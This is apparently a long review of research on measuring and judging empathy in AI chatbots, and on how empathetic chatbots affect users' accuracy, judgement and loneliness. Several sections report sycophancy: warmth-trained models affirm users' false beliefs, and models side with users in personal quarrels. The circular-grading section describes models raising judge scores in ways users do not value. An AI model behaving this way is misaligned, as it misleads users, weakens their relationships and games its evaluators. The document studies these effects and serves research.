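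A single poor reply was associated with a rating 0.66 points lower for the whole conversation on the five-point scale, after allowing for the other factors. In poor replies, the assistant often jumped to solutions or ignored details the user had already given. In one case, a participant worried about several unfinished projects received seven suggestions and said this was overwhelming. The assistant apologized but sent three more, and the participant called its empathy "superficial". It is unclear how much of the drop in ratings the poor replies caused, because the same people rated the replies and the conversation within minutes of each other. Someone who left disappointed may have then marked individual replies more harshly.

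The researchers also tested whether a model could predict users' ratings from the text. GPT-4o rated 672 of the conversations on the five-point scale. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.369 with the users', so the two rankings agreed only weakly. It chose the exact level 48.7% of the time, but always answering "very good" would have been right 46.7% of the time. It was within one level 96.0% of the time, slightly less than the 97.0% that always answering "good" would have achieved.

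These comparisons are somewhat unfair to GPT-4o, because users placed 90% of the conversations in the top two levels, which left little variation to detect. A newer model might also do better. But no model can tell from a transcript that a user wanted videos if the user never mentioned them, so the accuracy of any judge of transcripts is probably limited.

### A questionnaire for users

Users in *SENSE-7* gave seven ratings, but these rose and fell together so closely (Cronbach's alpha was .94) that they worked almost as a single score. Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues (2024) developed the *Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)*, a questionnaire that separates two parts of perceived empathy. They argued that earlier researchers had mostly reworded scales for human empathy without checking that the scales still worked for machines. They also wanted the user's own view, because research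 on therapy suggests that outside observers measure empathy less well.

The researchers began by interviewing 18 experts, without giving them a definition of empathy, and drew up 100 candidate statements. Other experts reduced these to 38. Next, 324 people rated the statements after hearing audio scenarios in which a system showed either high or low empathy. The researchers used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike, and kept 12 statements in two groups. They then tested these with another 396 people, using four video scenarios, and kept ten.

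Six of the ten items belong to a factor called Emotional Responsiveness. They cover whether the system considered the user's mental state, seemed emotionally intelligent, expressed emotions, sympathized, showed interest and helped the user cope. The other four, which make up Understanding and Trust, cover whether the system understood the user's goals, needs and intentions, and whether the user trusted it. Users rate each item on a 101-point slider from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

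The division is useful because a system can understand a request perfectly while showing no warmth, and a single score would hide this. The item about trust is a weak point because a user may trust a chatbot that sounds confident or comes from a well-known company, which would raise its empathy score. The people who tested the statements were responding to prepared scenarios, so the scale has better support as a measure of impressions than of what users feel after confiding in a system.

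### When models agree with experts

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares the other three kinds of scorer on the same 200 conversations between someone with a problem and someone offering support. Three communication experts, a varying number of online workers and three models answered 21 questions drawn from four scoring frameworks. The main results use one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

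The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the matches that two scorers would produce by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The weighted version used here penalizes large disagreements much more than small ones. These are the results for five of the questions and the median for all 21.

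| Question about the supporter | Between experts | Model and experts | Online workers and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged the person to say more? | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Gave practical advice? | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Would make the person feel understood? | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Paraphrased to show understanding? | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Dismissed the person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
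| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The model came much closer to the experts than the online workers did. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), which announced the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, describes the models as almost as good as experts. That is roughly right, but the medians make the model look better than it is, because the first column compares one expert with another, while the second compares the model with the middle mark of all three experts. The middle mark is steadier than any single expert's, so it is easier to match. For a fair comparison, the researchers could have measured how well each expert matched the other two combined.

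The model did best where the evidence is visible in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. It did worst on dismissed emotions, on which the experts agreed moderately well. That low result matters more than the median, because a developer who uses a model to screen a support chatbot particularly needs it to detect when the chatbot dismisses someone's emotions.

Online workers had trouble with the same question. In one conversation the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's problem as something everyone has. One online worker agreed, but others thought it validated emotions, encouraged elaboration or showed understanding. Online workers also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues suggest the workers gave supporters credit for meaning well.

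The people who received the support, however, agreed more with the online workers than with the experts. On the six questions with recipient ratings, the median kappa was 0.33 with online workers and 0.11 with experts. Experts may be measuring textbook technique and missing what comforts people, or recipients and online workers may both score generously. A rank correlation would help decide between these explanations, because kappa falls when one group scores consistently lower than the other, even if both rank the replies in the same order. Without one, a model's agreement with experts is good evidence about expressed empathy but poor evidence about perceived empathy.

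### Why HEART and SocialArena give opposite results

Two benchmarks from 2026 seem to give conflicting results on model judges. In *HEART*, which compares people's supportive replies with those of models, the judges agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. Wang and colleagues tested four model judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for SocialArena, which ranks models by human votes on role-played scenes. These judges did far worse than people on comparisons that three experts had labelled.

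| | *HEART* | SocialArena |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,125 | 152 |
| Choices open to the model judge | A or B | A, B, both good, both poor |
| Agreement, model judges (%) | 78.7 | 43–45 |
| Agreement, people (%) | 79.5 | 84 |
| Score from random guessing (%) | 50 | 25 |
| Model judges, adjusted for guessing | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| People, adjusted for guessing | 0.59 | 0.78 |

With 152 comparisons, the margin of error is about eight percentage points for a model judge and six for people, so the small sample explains very little of the roughly 40-point gap between them.

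Chance explains only part of the conflict. A judge with four choices will be right by luck less often than one with two, but the model judges in SocialArena still trail badly in the last two rows, which adjust for this. Adjusting for how often each label occurs makes them look worse. Across all of SocialArena, 43.6% of votes went to the second reply. If the 152 comparisons had the same mix, a program that always chose the second reply would have done about as well as the model judges.

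The number of choices could also matter because SocialArena's judges could avoid picking a winner. About 83% of human votes in SocialArena did name one. Suppose the model judges were right 79% of the time, as in *HEART*, when they picked a winner in those cases. They would still score only 44% overall if they answered "both good" or "both poor" in between a third and three-fifths of the cases where experts saw a winner. That is a lot of ties, but it is possible for models that tend to be polite. Wang and colleagues do not break the errors down by label, so this explanation remains open.

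The human figures are not equivalent either. *HEART* counts human–model agreement when the majority verdict of the model judges matches that of the human raters. Majorities even out individual mistakes, so if the 79.5% is the rate at which individual people agree, the comparison favours the models. In SocialArena, one person's answer had to match a label that three experts had checked. The published voting patterns imply that any two of its human judges chose the same label only about 57% of the time. If their errors were independent, each judge would match a correct label about 74% of the time, not 84%. The 152 comparisons may therefore have been clearer than most, or the people who took this test may have been better judges than most.

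The two benchmarks also gave people and models different instructions. *HEART* gave a scoring rubric to its model judges but not to its human raters. SocialArena gave its human judges detailed guidelines and worked examples, and reviewers gave further training to those whose work fell short. Under these guidelines, judges had to reject a compromise that would make a character look weak and cause trouble later, for example, and penalize any fact that the scene did not support. The model judges' prompt contained neither rule. It described how to judge a quarrel between a couple and noted that other situations might differ. Some of what looks like poor judgement may therefore come from not knowing the scoring rules.

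The last difference is the task. In *HEART*, judges compare two short replies to an unhappy person, and warmth is usually appropriate. Many SocialArena scenes involve a conflict of interests, in which the warmest answer may be a mistake. Results from *HEART* hint that this matters. When its five human raters had no clear consensus and the model judges' detailed scores were mixed, human–model agreement fell to 61.3%, or 0.23 after adjusting for guessing. This is close to the SocialArena figure. In cases of disagreement, the model judges tended to favor warm sentences that could have answered almost anyone's problem.

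The similarity between 0.23 and 0.25 may be a coincidence, because people disagreed with each other on *HEART*'s ambiguous cases but mostly agreed with the experts in SocialArena. The evidence suggests that ties, instructions and the task account for most of the conflict, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. An inexpensive experiment could measure this by giving the model judges SocialArena's full guidelines and then running the same 152 comparisons with and without ties. If agreement stayed low, the most likely reason would be the scenes themselves.

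For now, a model judge is a reasonable substitute for outside readers for choosing between two short supportive replies, but a poor one in scenes that call for firmness or bargaining. SocialArena's model judges also had to give reasons, which matched the experts' reasons in only 16–25% of cases, compared with 76% for people. Even when a model's verdict is correct, its reasons may therefore misidentify what is wrong with a reply.

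### Feeling empathy and scoring well

Researchers have also used a model judge to score people. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, asked 968 Americans to support a character played by GPT-4o who had a problem such as a lost job or a parent's death. Each person had three short conversations. GPT-4o then scored the participants for three desirable behaviours (encouraging the speaker to say more, validating emotions and showing understanding) and three undesirable ones (giving unrequested advice, turning the conversation to oneself and dismissing emotions).

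The participants had answered questionnaires about how empathetic they were in general. Their answers explained between 0.0% and 0.4% of the variation in the scores. After each conversation they also rated how much they had empathized with the character, shown understanding and encouraged it to say more. These ratings explained at most 2.7% of the variation in the corresponding scores. The researchers call this the "silent empathy effect", in which people feel empathy but do not know how to put it into words. Barrett-Lennard had found similarly weak links between therapists' own reports and their clients'.

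Their data strongly support the weak link but not every part of that explanation. A participant might feel a good deal for a bereaved friend and very little for a fictional character played by software. Participants and GPT-4o also answered different questions. While 87% of participants said they had shown the character that they understood its pain, GPT-4o gave only 9% a comparably high mark. But participants could have counted any sign of understanding, whereas GPT-4o was scoring paraphrase. Someone who wrote "I lost my dad last year too" might sincerely believe they had shown understanding, yet earn no credit for paraphrasing and lose points for talking about themselves.

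Some participants received feedback from an AI coach between conversations, and their scores rose by about one standard deviation. Two short videos by a human expert raised scores about half as much. The grading was circular, because GPT-4o played the character, coached the participants and marked the results, and the coach taught the same six behaviours that the judge scored. Participants may have become better at supporting people, or they may only have learned to give responses that GPT-4o scores highly.

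The researchers asked 150 outside readers which of two conversations scored by GPT-4o would make the person feel more heard. Readers agreed with GPT-4o more often as the gap between its scores grew. They chose the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time when the scores differed by one point, 73% when they differed by five and 93% when they differed by ten.

The typical benefit of coaching, a little under three points, is less impressive by this measure. The researchers write that an observer would prefer the coached conversation about two-thirds of the time, but the curve they fitted to the readers' choices gives about 58%. The readers also compared a general sample of conversations, rather than specifically comparing coached participants with uncoached ones. No real person was in distress, so nobody could report whether they had felt helped.

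### Circular grading and how to detect it

Circularity can arise even when different models write and judge the replies. Developers commonly train chatbots to produce replies that human raters prefer, often using another model to predict those preferences. A judge model trained on similar preferences will tend to score the same kinds of reply highly. Suppose that raters slightly favour replies that open with "I'm so sorry, that sounds incredibly hard." Training makes chatbots use such openings more often, and the judge gives them higher marks, so scores rise even though nobody has learned anything about what the bereaved woman needs.

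*HEART* partly guards against bias by having no model judge score replies from its own model family. This prevents judges from favouring their own family's replies, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the families share, and adding more model judges wouldn't either. There are signs of such a bias, since pairs of model judges agreed with each other in 85.9% of comparisons on average, more often than they agreed with people.

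Scoring can also be circular when the same rubric is used to prompt an assistant and to rate it. One of the assistants in *SENSE-7* was GPT-4 with a prompt based on the seven dimensions of empathy, and users then rated it on those dimensions. It scored 0.35 to 0.47 points higher than the other assistants. The users were real people who did not know which assistant they had, so they did experience an improvement, but the prompt had in effect given the assistant the scoring criteria. A separate questionnaire such as the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale would have been a more independent test.

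One way to expose circular grading is to give the judge replies with a known fault. Researchers could take a warm reply to one person's trouble and attach it to somebody else's, so the tone stays warm but the details no longer fit. If the judge barely lowers the score, it is rewarding tone. They could also add a dismissive sentence to a good reply, because Gemini 2.5 Pro matched experts poorly on whether replies were dismissive.

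Another check compares the judge's ratings with those of people who have never seen its rubric, such as *HEART*'s human raters. But outside readers may share the models' bias toward polished sympathy, because developers train models on the preferences of similar readers. A complete check therefore needs ratings from the people being helped, who should not know which version of a system they are using.

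The most direct test would be to record the judge's scores and the ratings of new users with real problems at regular intervals during a model's training. If the two rise together, the judge is measuring something that users value. If the judge's scores keep rising after users' ratings have levelled off, the model is learning to raise its scores in ways that users don't value. The test is worth the expense because, in Gong and colleagues' experiment, Llama's higher scores on belief-tracking stories did not make users prefer it.

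## Whether replies that feel empathetic help people

Suppose the woman whose mother has died tells the chatbot, mistakenly, that the hospice's morphine killed her mother. A reply that calls her anger justified and praises her instincts might get high ratings from her, from onlookers and from a model judge, but it would leave her with a false belief and a grievance against the nurses. Researchers cannot detect this harm from high ratings, so they also have to measure whether the replies are accurate, what people do after reading them, and how those people are faring weeks later.

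### Training a model to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a warmer style makes models less accurate. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer without changing their content. They then trained five 2024 models on the rewritten conversations: GPT-4o, Qwen-32b, Mistral-Small and two sizes of Llama.

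Each warm model and its original answered the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got 4% to 35% wrong, depending on the task, and the warm models did worse on all four tasks. In some versions of the questions, the researchers added a sentence about the user's feelings or a mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France.

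| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and an emotion | 8.9 |
| The question and sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a larger increase, 10 to 30 points, but the average on each task was only 4.9 to 8.6 points, so the abstract presumably describes particular models or conditions. The warm models did especially badly when a user was sad, which is when people are most likely to want warmth. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 summary of the same title, most models will confirm that coughing does not stop a heart attack, but a warm one might begin, "Coughing is an interesting response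 when someone is experiencing a heart attack".

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the gap only from 7.4 points to 7.0. Most importantly, the researchers trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, so training on these conversations did not by itself cause the errors.

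The experiment does not isolate the effect of empathy. The rewriting instructions, printed in the 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, combined empathy specific to the user's situation with reassurance, validation of feelings and the informal tone of a trusted friend. Any of these could have caused the errors. Reassurance is a plausible cause, because it is hard to reassure people while telling them they are wrong.

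### A reply that blames the training data

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the training data caused most of the decline in accuracy. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same source, with one version of each model trained on the original replies and another on warm rewrites. These are the average changes in accuracy across the three models, calculated from the published scores.

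| Test | Original replies (points) | Warm rewrites (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | −5.0 | −5.3 |

Training that left the tone unchanged hurt test results as much as training for a warm tone did. Shi and colleagues attribute the harm to distribution shift, a mismatch between the training material (long, rambling chats) and the tests (single factual questions).

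The two experiments are less contradictory than they look because Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on larger models, while Shi and colleagues trained only small ones, on about ten times as many conversations. Small models may lose accuracy after almost any such training, while larger ones may lose it only after warm training. Running the cold control on the smallest Llama would be an easy way to test this.

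The reply also does not overturn the most worrying result. Its main test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was a forced choice on which the original Llama resisted the user's view only 3.7% of the time, so its score could hardly get worse. In a further experiment, Shi and colleagues used 4,803 training examples chosen to resemble the tests. Warm training did little harm to factual recall, but it lowered scores on a test of honesty under pressure by 23, 9 and 13 points in the three models. Training that varied the tone by subject, with warmth reserved for emotional support, did better on that test in all three. These figures suggest that uniform warmth itself does harm.

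Two studies suggest that developers can avoid some of the harm from making models warmer. When Shi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, its general-knowledge score fell from 73% to 62%, but a prompt that asked for warmth only with emotional content caused no such drop. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a training method that made models warmer and safer than before, whereas ordinary warmth training made them less safe.

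Users may find it hard to notice the errors. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, had 115 people talk to chatbots prompted to show different levels of warmth, competence and empathy. Competence affected trust most, but warmth also raised it, by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. Showing an understanding of the user's feelings also raised trust, but claiming to share those feelings did not. If a change in style makes a model slightly less accurate and slightly more trusted, users will check its answers less even though more of them are wrong.

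### Agreeing with people about their quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied personal conflicts, where errors are harder to count than in factual questions because there is no answer key. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

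The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, over eight rounds. Some talked to a sycophantic version, which endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models did, and others talked to a version that did not. People who used the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated its replies 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

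So people preferred the version that made them less willing to repair a relationship. That version was also less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. A reply can therefore take the user's perspective very well without considering that of the other person, such as the user's sister.

The study compared two chatbots, so it can't show whether the sycophantic one left people worse off than no conversation would have. The other chatbot may have improved their judgement. People also reported only what they intended to do, minutes after the conversation, and nobody checked who apologized.

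### Relief after one conversation

The best evidence for empathetic chatbots comes from short experiments. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, one of the experiments varied the chatbot's manner. A useless chatbot had no effect on loneliness, and a helpful but unempathetic one had a small effect. Loneliness fell most after a 15-minute conversation with a chatbot that was helpful, empathetic, friendly and upbeat.

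This is unusually direct evidence that an empathetic manner does people some good, though friendliness and cheerfulness varied along with empathy. In a further study, participants talked to the chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week and again felt less lonely. But people often feel less lonely just after pleasant company, and longer trials have mostly failed to find that participants become less lonely in general.

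### Effects over weeks

Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to text a chatbot, text another new student they didn't know, or write a brief journal entry every day for two weeks. The chatbot, Sam, followed principles from research on good relationships, while the other student got no such instructions. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and Sam did no better than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports a drop in loneliness of around 9%. A stranger on the same campus can become a friend, which may matter more than how well the stranger or the chatbot writes.

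A three-week trial with 183 people also found no benefit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared daily chats with Replika, a popular companion app, with daily word games. Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). It also did not seem especially addictive, since the word games were more habit-forming four weeks later.

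The most informative trial for the question of perceived empathy is by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted how strongly a Llama model tried to befriend people by changing its internal activity directly. In simplified form:

h′ = h + λv

Here *h* is the model's internal state as it writes, *v* is a direction in that state associated with relationship-seeking, and λ is the dose, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very friendly). The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to different doses and had them talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

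The friendlier versions of the model increased people's feelings of connection and of being understood by about 10 percentage points, and their sadness when conversations ended by 6 points. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. Users found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. People who discussed emotional topics relied on the model more than those who discussed politics, and that difference grew over the month.

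Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The conversations increased loneliness and depressive feelings, lowered life satisfaction and led to more dinners alone. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, the trial had 12,365 participants, and those in the AI group rated their conversations as more pleasant than the control group did.

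The size of the trial may explain why it found harm where others found nothing. By a rough calculation, a trial with 12,365 people in two equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. One with 183 people, like the Replika trial, can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or larger, so it could easily miss a small harm. The larger trial's control group also did not spend time each day describing their personal lives. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations may prolong rumination, and a diary might do the same. Adding a group that kept a diary, as Li did, would separate the effect of the AI from the effect of dwelling on one's problems.

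In at least one longer trial, PsyPost reports, students assigned to use Replika became less lonely than students offered the usual campus support. But the benefit may have come from having a plan, because the Replika group followed a detailed one of deep conversations, psychological assessments and academic help, while the other students had optional counselling and events.

### Taking AI away, and following users for a year

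Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, whereas the usual experiment assigns people to use one. Some gave them up for two weeks and the rest for one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Emotional state did not change measurably.

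*A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) reports the effects in its title, but the participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so the result provides little evidence about empathy. It suggests that AI can displace human contact without offering any comfort, because some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to a chatbot. The evidence is modest. Dolan notes that the researchers designed the study to detect effects three times as large as those they found and departed from their planned analysis, although the original analysis gave similar estimates. About 81% of the two-week group kept to the break, compared with 92% of the one-day group.

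Observational studies of chatbot users are hard to interpret because lonely people seek out chatbots. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who increased their social use of chatbots later felt lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. They did not later feel less connected on a broader and more stable measure of social connection, but people who felt less connected on that measure later used chatbots more. This last finding is a reason to distrust simple comparisons between users and non-users.

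*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. Only 439 answered again about a year later. The researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts, but if people who were doing well had lost interest in the survey, no correction would be certain to make up for their absence. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* adds that confiding in a companion was associated with worse outcomes, the reverse of what usually happens when people confide in each other.

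### How many people this concerns

Estimates of how many people use AI for companionship or emotional support depend heavily on the survey question. Before their trial, Kirk and colleagues surveyed its 2,028 participants, a sample chosen to match the British census. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, while 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and 5% used products designed for companionship. The Association for Psychological Science's figure of nearly a quarter of American adults also counts use for mental health advice, and its article does not name the survey behind the figure.

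Counting messages gives a much smaller number. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, in which 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. Both figures can be true if many people turn to AI for support occasionally but few do so often. Trials that require a daily personal conversation therefore test a habit that perhaps one user in 25 has.

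### Support for people who have none, or a habit of being agreed with

One argument for making chatbots widely available is that they can reach people who would otherwise talk to nobody, because they cost little, do not tire and answer at any hour. The Association for Psychological Science mentions older adults, people in remote places and those who find ordinary socializing hard. It also describes ElliQ, a companion robot that prompts its users to contact their families. Osmonbekov reports that loneliness fell in a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot, but mentions no comparison group. The chatbot may not have caused the improvement, because lonely people who join a programme often feel somewhat better later whether or not it works.

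The trials with null or harmful results mostly recruited students or the general public, so they don't refute this reading. Talking to a chatbot may replace time with friends for people who have them, while a housebound person might otherwise have watched television. Researchers could test this by recruiting isolated people, or people on a waiting list for therapy, giving half of them a chatbot, and comparing the two groups' loneliness, distress and use of human help some months later.

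The opposite worry is that constant agreement weakens people's judgement and their relationships. Desmond Ong told the Association for Psychological Science that a person who takes every problem to an agreeable AI may never learn to handle problems alone, which he calls "emotional offloading". Cheng and colleagues' results support the worry about judgement, at least for a few minutes after a conversation. To test the rest, researchers would have to find out whether people actually apologized after a quarrel, ask the other person how the relationship stood, and see how users coped with a setback without a chatbot. Adolescents matter most because they are still learning these skills, but the trials above recruited adults and university students.

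Both readings could be right, whether about different people or about the same person. For example, a chatbot might help a widower get through his evenings and also encourage him to stop speaking to his son.

### Perceived empathy as a predictor of benefit

Perceived empathy predicts fairly well how someone will feel when a conversation ends, but so far it has been a poor predictor of how they will feel a month later. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt better understood but were no better off. Participants in France enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, participants preferred the replies that made them less willing to make peace, though the study did not measure empathy itself.

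None of these trials varied empathy separately from friendliness, flattery and claims of lived experience. A chatbot that showed real understanding but disagreed when necessary might do better than any they tested. Most research that measures empathy directly ends too soon to test this. APS Observer's *Teaching* column notes that many of the 23 studies in the review *AI-Generated Empathy* were short-term and paid little attention to loneliness or wellbeing.

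The missing study would recruit people seeking help, such as the recently bereaved. It would give them chatbots that differed in how much empathy they expressed but were equally accurate and equally willing to disagree, and record how understood each person felt. It would then follow them for months, including the period after friends had stopped checking in.

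## Whether good performance shows understanding

People who ask whether a chatbot's empathy is "genuine" may be asking whether the system represents the other person's state of mind and uses that representation to choose its reply. They may instead be asking whether it feels anything, or cares what happens to the person. The answers can differ. A hostage negotiator may understand a gunman's fears without sympathizing with him, and a toddler may cry along with his mother without knowing what upset her. Better tests and studies of what happens inside models can help answer the first question, but the answer to the second depends partly on how one defines empathy.

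### What an empathy score should correlate with

Nobody can observe an ability directly. Psychologists infer it from scores, and the simplest statement of how the two relate is:

score = loading × ability + error

The loading is how strongly the test depends on the ability, and the error covers everything else, from ambiguous questions to luck. With scores in standard units, a loading of .80 means that the ability accounts for 64% of the variation in scores (.80 squared). Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the general form, x = Lf + e, where x is a list of test scores, f a list of abilities, L a table of loadings and e the errors. One test can then draw on several abilities. For an empathy test, the important case is:

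score = a × general ability + b × empathy + error

Whoever named the test assumed that *b* is large. A high score cannot show this, because a model with strong general ability could do well even if *b* were zero.

Psychologists look for three kinds of evidence that a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with tests of different abilities. It has predictive validity if its scores predict something outside the test that the ability should affect, such as how understood new users feel.

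The correlations in this table are invented. They illustrate an imaginary study in which researchers gave many models two empathy tests and several general tests, then let users talk to each model.

| | Empathy test A | Empathy test B | General ability | Users feel understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy test A | 1 | .56 | .80 | .40 |
| Empathy test B | .56 | 1 | .70 | .35 |
| General ability | .80 | .70 | 1 | .50 |

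The two empathy tests correlate with each other as they would if general ability were all they had in common. Their correlations with general ability are .80 and .70, and the product of these is .56, which is the tests' correlation with each other. General ability correlates .50 with what users report, and the same multiplication gives each test's correlation with those reports (.80 × .50 = .40 and .70 × .50 = .35). A company choosing among these models could therefore ignore both empathy tests and look at general ability.

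If the two tests had correlated .80 with each other, general ability alone could not have explained it. The tests would also have had to share something else, which might be empathy or might be a feature of the scoring, such as a model judge that likes long replies. Real measures of general ability also contain error, which makes the check too lenient. Suppose the general tests in the example correlated only .90 with the ability itself. The empathy tests would then correlate .72 and .63 with them, the product would be .45, and the remaining .11 of the correlation would look like empathy although none was there.

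### Applying the standard to language models

Researchers who study language models often start with a benchmark and name it after a complex ability. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, wants them to start with a theory. A nomological network, an idea from a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, is a map of how an ability should relate to other abilities and to observable things. Researchers would first write down which narrow tasks make up the ability and how it should correlate with other abilities. They would then build a benchmark for each task and check that the items represent the task, that independent benchmarks of the same task agree, and that the scores predict the outcome of interest, which Freiesleben calls criterion validity. Next they would combine the tasks into a score for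 the whole ability and see whether its correlations matched the predictions. If they didn't, the benchmark or the theory would have to change.

This is much more than most social benchmarks offer. *NICE*, for example, divides social intelligence into 34 facets but tested only five models, far too few to show whether the facets belong together.

The last step is the hardest, as Freiesleben acknowledges, because a failed prediction does not show whether the benchmark or the theory behind the prediction is wrong. In his example, he expects reasoning to be unrelated to social or emotional intelligence, yet *HEART*'s ratings of supportive replies correlated .70 with general ability. Freiesleben would suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark design is less mature than the design of psychological tests. But his expectation comes from research on people and may be wrong for models. Most of a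 model's abilities tend to improve together when a developer makes it larger, and nothing comparable happens to people.

In a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns measured how strongly scores on 19 reasoning and language tasks correlate across 4,395 publicly available models. The average correlation between tasks was .64. In a conventional analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and it rose with the number of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Earlier researchers had interpreted such a factor as general ability. Kearns argues that it is mostly a proxy for model size, and proposes an analysis in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores. This analysis produced two large factors and a smaller one instead of one dominant factor.

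The evidence for that interpretation is mixed. Adjusting for parameter count lowered the average correlation between tasks only from .64 to .48, so something else accounts for much of what the tasks share. The dominant factor also split into much the same three factors when Kearns left parameter count out but converted the scores to a logistic scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The change of scale may therefore explain most of the split. The new analysis predicted scores on unseen tasks somewhat better than a rival method, but the difference was not statistically significant.

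Despite these problems, anyone who claims that a model has a separate social ability still has to show that the scores reflect more than general improvement. None of Kearns's tasks measured empathy, but one tested sarcasm detection, and it depended mainly on the same factor as a task about judging causes. However, this is only one task, and a set of tests designed for reasoning could hardly have revealed a social factor.

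### Is social skill separate from problem-solving?

Wang and colleagues call social intelligence "largely orthogonal" to problem-solving, which is a claim about discriminant validity. The obvious evidence would be the correlation between the two across all 15 SocialArena models, but they cite only two mismatched pairs (Qwen3.5 with Qwen3 Max, and GLM-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5).

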